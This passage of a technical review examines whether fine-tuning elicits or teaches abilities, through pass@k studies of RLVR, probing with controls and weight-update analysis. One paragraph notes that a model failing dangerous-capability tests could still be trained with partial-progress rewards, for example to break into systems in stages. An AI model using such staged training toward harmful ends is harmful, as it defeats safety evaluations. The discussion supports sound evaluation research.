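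The control would take fairly little compute. Researchers could pretrain a model on invented biographies or a made-up grammar, as in the known-answer experiments, then use TinyLoRA to train it on material they had left out. They should test new facts and new rules separately, because a few hundred random facts can't fit into 13 parameters, and failure to learn them would show only that the adapter was too small. A simple new rule might fit easily. If 13 parameters were enough to teach one, a small update would no longer be good evidence that a model already had the skill.

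## Could the base model already do it if sampled often enough?

Repeated sampling tests the base model directly, whereas labels, bits and trainable parameters measure the training. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, training that makes it succeed every time has probably surfaced a skill rather than taught one.

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

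pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, and putting an estimate of it into this formula gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator avoids this. Researchers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out the chance that k answers picked from those n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct answers out of 256, this formula gives a pass@128 of 75%, while putting 2/256 into the first formula gives 63%.

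The result depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 tries on average has a pass@128 of about 1% and a pass@10,000 of about 63%. A researcher would almost certainly call the problem beyond the model after 128 attempts, but would probably call it within reach after 10,000. So whether the base model could already do something can only be answered for a stated number of attempts.

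### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives models abilities that their base models lack. For maths, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from school problems to AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

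The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts (k) grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Another trained model, chosen because it was especially good at AIME, started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but lost its lead. Code and visual maths problems showed the same pattern. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

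Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others. They also report that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, which is consistent with their conclusion, though they checked this on only two AIME problems.

The comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, shows that the test can detect a gain in coverage. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k.

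*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with their starting models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. One of the trained models came from ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run that started from a small Qwen model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Out of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388, only the trained model solved 48, and only the starting model solved 175.

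Two runs of the same model would also differ on some questions, because the model may solve a question it rarely gets right in only one run. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is far too lopsided for that. All eight trained models lost more questions than they gained, though some only by a little. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gained 16 and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

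Results vary between tasks in ways the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring task, the ProRL model got 96% of questions right in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, which looks like pure elicitation. On counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

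Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model scored 40.8% and the SFT model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model only 55.2%. The SFT model had worked solutions to learn from, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it does show that the base model could have learned to solve more problems than it did through reinforcement learning.

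Newer work has mostly found the same crossing. In *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026), the base model matched or passed a model trained with GRPO as k rose to 256. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this "pass@k inversion" and argues that researchers can't properly test whether RLVR adds solutions until they stop it from destroying ones the base model already had.

### Lucky answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would give a pass@1024 of about 64%. With 8,192 guesses per problem, the figure would be over 99.9%. Wu and colleagues report that both models scored lower than this on AIME 2024 with the same number of attempts, with the starting model solving 93.3% of problems and the ProRL model 83.3%.

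Language models don't guess evenly across a thousand numbers, so this doesn't prove that the models were guessing. But it makes a score at that budget poor evidence of mathematical ability. The comparison may also be unfair to the trained model. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL roughly halved the entropy of the model's final answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. A model whose answers vary less will get fewer right by chance, so chance could explain some of the base model's lead at large k.

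Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to problems it solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, they found one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge. The code results are even harder to attribute to guessing, since a program has to pass every test.

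Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure, CoT-Pass@K, that counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought (the written reasoning) and the final answer are correct. A model that guessed uniformly on an AIME problem would have a pass@1024 of 64% but a CoT-Pass@1024 of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the more optimistic studies, which find that RLVR can encourage correct reasoning when the score takes the reasoning into account.

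This is the right thing to measure, but nobody can read a thousand solutions to every problem, so a program has to judge the reasoning. If the program wrongly accepts one bad solution in a thousand, the score at 1,024 attempts is back at 64% even when every solution is bad. Any measure that needs only one success is very sensitive to rare grading mistakes.

### Training that goes past the base model

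Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. Their method, ProRL, trains the model for much longer than usual and uses several measures to keep it exploring. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL expanded what the model could do on tasks where the base model did badly, specifically letter puzzles laid out in two dimensions.

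The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues also found tasks where the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of samples they showed, including one-dimensional pattern puzzles and another graph-colouring task. Of the 48 questions that only the second ProRL model solved, 39 were outside maths. So ProRL probably extended what the model could solve on some unusual tasks, but reduced it by more elsewhere.

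Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) also found differences between subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, a set of 92,000 problems from six domains. On AIME, the smaller trained model lost its lead over its base model at k = 64, but the larger one kept its lead at every k tested. On zebra puzzles, where the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house, both trained models solved puzzles that their base models couldn't.

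Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining data, which contains far more maths than zebra puzzles. In a separate experiment, maths, code and science scores rose even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other domains, while logic, simulation and table-reading improved mainly with training on their own kind of problem. This supports their explanation, because a model that gets better at maths by practising something else could probably already do the maths.

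The effect of model size is less clear. Cheng and colleagues suggest that stronger base models may find new solutions more easily. *LUMOS* (2026) instead suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models and mostly makes sampling more efficient at 32 billion parameters, though the paper didn't test large k.

Trained models fall behind partly because of how researchers sample them. Cheng and colleagues raised pass@k at large k by using a higher temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

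### Problems the base model never solved

On ordinary benchmarks, a base model with a large budget solves nearly everything, which leaves little room for a trained model to show anything new. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, therefore collected school-level competition problems that common open models failed in 1,024 attempts. They then measured what share of a base model's failures a trained version could solve with the same budget:

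| Training | Trained model | Problems the base model failed | Share now solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 115 | 5.2% |
| RLVR | ProRL, first version | 115 | 7.8% |
| RLVR | ProRL, second version | 115 | 9.6% |
| RLVR | Skywork-OR1-7B | 99 | 21.2% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-4B | 112 | 58.9% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-8B | 116 | 66.4% |

The lower figures may not mean much, because chance alone could produce a few per cent of "expansion". Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 2,000 tries on average. It has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, in which case the problem is counted as one it can't solve. If researchers then gave the same model another 1,024 attempts, with no training, it would have a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once. A second run of the base model would be an easy control.

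Nothing like that can account for 59% or 66%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the distilled models had different base models and training, so the comparison with RLVR is only illustrative. Still, the comparison fits what Yue and colleagues found. Training on a stronger model's solutions exposes a student model to steps it would rarely or never have generated on its own.

The clearest case of RLVR taking a model beyond what its base model could do comes from Sun and colleagues. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining text couldn't have contained solutions in that form. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red,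 blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, got nowhere because no attempt ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then tried training in two stages:

1. They rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct.
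2. They switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For roughly 450 steps almost nothing happened. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving 100% of the test puzzles.

Zero successes in 12,800 attempts suggests that the original model's average success rate was below about 0.025%. It might still have solved some puzzles with 10,000 attempts at each. But ordinary RLVR sampled hundreds of further attempts at every step and none earned a reward, so the solutions were out of reach for most practical purposes.

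The model probably learned something fairly narrow. The same basic design should work for every puzzle in the family, with only the pattern changed, which would explain why the success rate jumped once the model had found it. The model very likely already knew how to search for a pattern in an ordinary programming language, and had to work out how to do it with the two kinds of component that Manufactoria allows. That is closer to learning to combine known string functions than to learning about patterns from scratch.

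The staged method also doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial reward rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Training on easier puzzles first could replace the partial reward, but only if they were the right kind. Training on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete success, but training on a similarly difficult family about comparing numbers didn't.

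Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the same obstacle to RLVR with a few worked examples. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model 256 times per problem to find problems that it could barely solve or that were just beyond its ability. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged across five models and three maths benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed, and failed only 38 that the base models had solved.

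This isn't evidence about RLVR alone, because the teacher supplied new information. The baselines are also oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model made for this sort of reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, while random guessing would reach about 23% with 256. A model that scores below that is probably failing to give usable answers, perhaps because it reaches its output limit. Some of the 9.8 points may therefore come from learning to finish answers, as happened with Qwen in the one-problem experiment.

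A fall in the total number of problems a model can solve doesn't rule out new solutions, because the model may be losing old ones faster than it gains new ones. In the experiments in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Restricting the training updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved often could lower it, which the paper attributes to overtraining.

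### What is within reach?

Li and Liu propose judging fine-tuning against the set of behaviours the base model could already produce in practice, which they call its accessible support. This set depends on the model, the sampling method, how researchers grade answers, and the budget for sampling and search. Training elicits when it makes behaviours in the set more reliable and teaches when it adds new ones.

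To see how far reward alone can take a model, they consider training that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model:

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p₀(y)]

The sums run over all possible answers y, and the symbols mean the same as in the reweighting formula, with p₀ for the base model and q for the trained one. The probabilities q(y) have to add up to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of. At the best q, a small change in the probability of any answer makes no difference, so

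R(y) − β ln[q(y) / p₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), multiplied by a constant that makes the total equal one. This is the reweighting formula.

Now take a rare correct answer a and a common wrong answer b. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant:

ln[q(a) / q(b)] = ln[p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

So a overtakes b if

R(a) − R(b) > β · ln[p₀(b) / p₀(a)]

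Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer half the time and the correct one once in a million tries, and training rewards the correct answer with 1 and the wrong one with 0. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is about 13.1, so the correct answer becomes the more likely one only if β is below about 0.076. At β = 0.1, the correct answer is still 23 times less likely than the wrong one after training. At β = 0.05, it is about 970 times more likely. A modest change in a training setting can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

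The formula describes where training would end up if it could account for every possible answer. Real training learns only from answers the model samples. A model that makes 16 attempts at a problem on each of 1,000 occasions has about a 1.6% chance of ever sampling a one-in-a-million answer. GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, because it compares each reward with the group's average.

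This is probably a bigger obstacle than the penalty. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main training runs, as did Cheng and colleagues. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower. By the formula, a penalty that weak lets the reward multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it can't be keeping correct answers rare. ProRL does use a penalty, but it periodically resets the model it measures drift from. If each phase reached its ideal result at β = 0.1, two phases would multiply the odds by e²⁰ instead of e¹⁰.

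Li and Liu distinguish four situations, or regimes:

- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the base model already does the thing fairly reliably, and the training examples cover it well. Most training in format and style belongs here.
- Tail reweighting: the behaviour is rare but turns up with enough sampling. The graph-colouring task that both models eventually solved completely is a good example.
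- Barrier-crossing discovery: success requires a series of unlikely steps. Suppose there are five, each with a 1% chance. The whole solution appears once in 10 billion tries, but if something rewards or saves each correct step, about a hundred tries per step are enough on average. The partial rewards in Manufactoria probably worked somewhat like this.
- Unsupported: the base model gives the behaviour no probability, so reweighting has nothing to work on. The model needs new information, tools or a different learning process.

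If the unsupported regime means outputs to which the base model gives zero probability, it is almost empty. A language model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so every finite text that the generation rules allow has some probability. Even GPT-2 would produce any published mathematical proof that fits within its length limit if someone sampled it for long enough. If the base model's ceiling included everything with a probability above zero, no amount of training could count as teaching.

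Sampling settings complicate this slightly. Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which picks each token from only the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. Some texts then have zero probability, but only because the researchers' setting excludes them. Changing top-p to 1 would make those texts possible again, but it would be strange to say that the model had gained a skill.

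### "Did not" and "cannot"

The dispute over RLVR mixes two claims. The first is that the methods tested so far mostly haven't taken models beyond what their base models could do with many attempts. The second is that RLVR can't do this even in principle. The evidence for the first claim is good for maths and for the open models studied, even after allowing for some lucky guesses.

The first version of *The Invisible Leash* leaned towards the second claim in its abstract, which described RLVR as unable to sample solutions that start with zero probability. This is true, but it rules out very little if hardly any solution starts at zero. The revised version acknowledges that softmax gives every token some probability, and that training can make a solution the base model would almost never sample likely enough to be sampled. Its subtitle has changed from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin"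 to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

One clear success is enough to refute the second claim for a given budget, but no number of failed attempts could establish it. Manufactoria is one such success at 128 attempts, and the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues' model discovered are another at 1,024. Yue and colleagues describe trained models as bounded by their base models, but they leave open whether more training could get past that limit, and they suggest trying better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment.

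If a model fails a thousand times when sampled in a test for dangerous behaviour, ordinary users will rarely see that behaviour, but the model could still succeed after someone trained it with a reward for partial progress. Partial progress is fairly easy to measure for many harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer system in stages.

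## If a probe can read the answer from frozen activations, did the model already know it?

A probe reads a model's activations directly, so it can find answers that the model computed but never wrote, which repeated sampling would miss.

Suppose the task is to judge sums such as "48 + 17 = 75". Researchers run the base model on a few thousand of them and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers for each sum. Leaving the model unchanged, they train a linear classifier on the true labels:

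P(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The researchers test this probe on new sums, because a classifier with so many weights can usually fit any labels on 4,000 training sums, even random ones. Finally, they compare its accuracy with the fine-tuned model's. If the two match, the information was already present and easy to read, and fine-tuning probably just connected it to the output. (Probing the last layer is much like training only the output layer.)

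Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies support this inference. Fine-tuning brought out few of the facts from the model whose activations an early probe could barely read, and nearly all of them from the model that the probe could read almost perfectly.

On ordinary language tasks, probes match fine-tuning less closely. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, linear probes averaged 72% and full fine-tuning averaged 82%, both trained on correct labels. Fine-tuning may have taught the model what it needed for the extra ten points, or the model may already have held that information where the probes couldn't read it, either at an earlier layer or in a form that isn't linear. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a weak model's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, so part of the gap probably came from how readable the information was.

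### Right answers that never come out

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to look for facts that models encode but don't express. The researchers asked instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it wasn't among them.

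They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. External scores included the probability that the model would write the answer and the probability that it would call the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations after the question and answer.

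One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Ranking answers by Gemma's probability of writing them put the right answer first in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

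On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 samples. A researcher using pass@1000 would have concluded that the model lacked those facts.

Luck probably explains little of this. On the spouse questions, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. But the probe may have partly learned to score names higher when they look like database entries, because every right answer in its training data matched the database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature.

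Recognising a name is also easier than recalling it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing the answer the model was most likely to write gave 22.3%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when they added the true answer to the list. They didn't test whether fine-tuning on such questions can make the models produce these facts unaided.

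### Hidden, or just above the threshold?

A model can also give the same answer to every question even when a probe can read the correct answers from its activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 50%.

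But the model's own output scores were nearly as informative. The margin of its "YES" score over its "NO" score was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.89), but it never fell below zero. Changing a single number, the decision threshold, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised it almost as much. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output margin nearly disappeared (0.989 against 0.980).

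This is about as clear a case of elicitation as there is, so researchers should compare a probe with the model's output probabilities as well as its written answers. It doesn't explain away the *Inside-Out* result, though, because that study ranked answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change their order.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

The main objection to probing is that activations preserve nearly everything about the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data could therefore learn any task. In the extreme case, the probe could be a second language model that reconstructs the question and answers it itself, so its success would be no evidence about what the first model knew.

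Their remedy is a control task with random labels. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

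| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second can memorise far more, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so accuracy on this control depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, not only on the probe.

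Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort the probe needs. They used much the same Alice-and-Bob scheme as EDL, except that Alice and Bob share the activations and train a probe on them instead of training the model itself. Alice's message is longer when the labels are harder to learn from the activations.

For ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random tags right. The code lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. In the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags.

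These checks are good at catching memorisation but less useful when the probe could learn a simple rule from its labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline, while most probes trained on the real labels scored close to 100%. A probe that had learned the rule from its labels would also pass that test, because shuffled labels follow no rule. A short code shows that the labels are easy to predict from the activations, but that could be true even if the model had never applied the rule.

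A tougher test is to keep the probe simple and change the questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition, the model learned to accept Bob's sums only if the first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUC between untruthful and truthful answers. A probe that only predicted the model's output would have reproduced Bob's errors. But those errors came from fine-tuning, mostly through small LoRA updates, so the truth may have been easier to find than in a model that is wrong for other reasons.

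Researchers can also train a probe without labels, so that it has no labels to learn the task from. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. They then looked for a direction in the activations that gave the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ with a low value of

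[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The extra 12.5 points from labels could come from reading the activations better or from learning the tasks. Training without labels can also find a direction that is consistent but doesn't track the truth. When Mallen and colleagues trained this kind of probe on all their examples, including Bob's, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions.

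### A probe that learned the labelling scheme

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to an AI assistant by three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as booking a flight. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, linear probes got all three right on 94% of 920 test requests. When prompted with the definitions and four solved examples, the model itself answered all three correctly on only 68%.

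The probes had a big advantage because they had trained on 1,600 labelled requests, and the labels reflected conventions as well as facts. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user intends to book one, because the rule follows the literal verb. The prompt included that rule, and the model scored 98% on the third question, against 99% for the probe. Most of the gap came from the first question, whether a request needs outside information, where the model scored 79% and the probe 97%. The answer to that question depends partly on what the researchers assume a model already knows.

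Three classifiers with no access to Llama, trained on the same 1,600 requests, scored 83% to 86% from the text alone, and one of them used only words and word pairs. Learning the labelling scheme from the training labels could therefore account for roughly 15 to 18 points of the probe's 26-point lead over the stated answers. On Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, a classifier using a separate text encoder had an AUC of only 0.64, against 0.96 for the probe, so that probe was much more clearly reading something the model had computed. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a related control, in which the probe reads a different model's activations for the same question.

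Llama's activations seem to contain information beyond the wording of the requests. On 220 requests written to mislead, the probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. One of these requests mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which sounds like live data, but the request already included the figure the user wanted. Choo and colleagues don't score the model's stated answers on these requests, so it's unclear whether the gap between the probes and the stated answers persists there. They also acknowledge that other prompts or further training might get the model to state the labels correctly.

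A useful control would be to invent a second scheme with equally clear rules, such as one based on what the user ultimately wants, and train probes on it too. If those probes were just as accurate, the 94% would be poor evidence that Llama already sorted requests the way the researchers do.

### Information that the model doesn't use

Even when a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use what the probe reads. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), one set of probes on the models' activations identified the right answer more often than the models did. Another set used the activations to predict which answer the models would choose, often with over 90% accuracy.

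Causal tests show whether information affects behaviour. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction carrying some information, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed. In another test, called patching, researchers copy activations from one input into the model's processing of another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports patching results for image models that count objects. Patching the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes could read little there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain activations, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

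These tests can mislead too. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may have the same information elsewhere. In the words of the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". The probe may also point to the wrong features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) switched off features inside a model that were related to a truth probe. Switching off features chosen partly for how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off those most closely aligned with the probe.

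Information that a probe finds but the model doesn't use may still be latent knowledge that fine-tuning could elicit. Removing it should have little effect, because the model wasn't using it. A more informative test is to strengthen the signal and see whether the model starts giving right answers. If it does, the rest of the model can already act on the information, as when Park and colleagues got their image generator to draw small blue circles by altering its representations. If it doesn't, fine-tuning may have to build the missing connection, which is closer to teaching.

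### Skills that need many steps

Probes can also miss a skill that the model uses by writing out intermediate steps. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked models whether the ant ended up at a given position. On short paths, the probe had an AUC of 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the AUC was 0.58, and the model's output margin did no better. They conclude that there was no hidden answer, which is probably true of the activations they probed. But the model might do much better if it wrote down the ant's position after each move, because it would then only have to work out one move at a time.

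A proof is even harder to probe for. Researchers could train a probe to predict whether a statement is true, but it might rely on how true statements usually look, and its success wouldn't show that the model could find the steps of a proof. They could instead probe during the proof for whether the next step is right, but by then the steps the model has already written may have supplied most of what it needs. A model could be able to write a page-long proof even if none of it can be read from the activations at the end of the question. Much of the dispute over RLVR concerns tasks like this, where a failed probe is very weak evidence that training taught the model anything.

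## What changes inside the model during fine-tuning?

Researchers apply probes to the base model alone, but they can also compare it with the fine-tuned model. The theory is that eliciting a skill should leave most of the model's internal mechanisms unchanged, while teaching one should add new mechanisms. Researchers can measure how far the weights moved or how similar the two models' activations are on the same text, or they can identify which components perform the task before and after fine-tuning.

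### How far the weights move

The update to a weight matrix, ΔW, is its fine-tuned weights minus its original ones. Researchers usually measure the update's size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They also measure the share of weights that changed and the update's rank, which is the number of independent directions it uses.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They then repeated two of the training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. The results were at least as good. On MATH500, for example, the model scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% in the original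 run.

Much of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT in how many weights appear to change comes from rounding, so it doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning elicits and SFT teaches. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so a weight would need about 20 updates in the same direction to round to the next value. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates add up, but a weight that hasn't moved far enough looks unchanged in the released model.

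Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99% of the rounded values did not change between steps. They cite earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely at higher precision eliminated this effect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, largely removed it by raising the learning rate.

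The share of weights that fine-tuning changes also depends on the optimiser and the length of training. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent changes very few weights in reinforcement learning, partly because it doesn't adapt the step size to each weight as the usual optimiser, Adam, does. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, the share of unchanged weights fell during training, then levelled off at around 80%. ProRL, which trained for thousands of steps, left 36% to 38% of the weights unchanged by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' measure, compared with 54% for DeepScaleR, which started from the same model. ProRL may have taught the model more, but the number of steps could explain the difference just as well.

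Rounding doesn't fully explain which weights change. Five reinforcement learning runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give about 0.43. So the base model partly determines where the changes occur, whatever the training is about.

Mukherjee and colleagues think updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. This explanation is more relevant to elicitation, but a model can still learn something new from training on its own answers. Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve Manufactoria puzzles this way, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model found its shortcuts the same way.

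### Rank, noise and new directions

The rank of an update depends on how researchers measure it. An update with a strength of 3 in one direction and 1 in each of three others has a rank of 4 if they count directions. Its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest square, is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.3.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions and compared the update with random noise. When Altaf counted all but the weakest directions, the two looked almost alike, with the update at 97% of full rank and the noise at 99.6%. But the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than the noise's. Both results are correct because the update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Neither measure showed what the training was for. Training on Wikipedia articles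 or Python code produced updates of much the same shape as training on instructions. Training on human preferences also produced the same shape whether the preference labels were real or half had been swapped at random.

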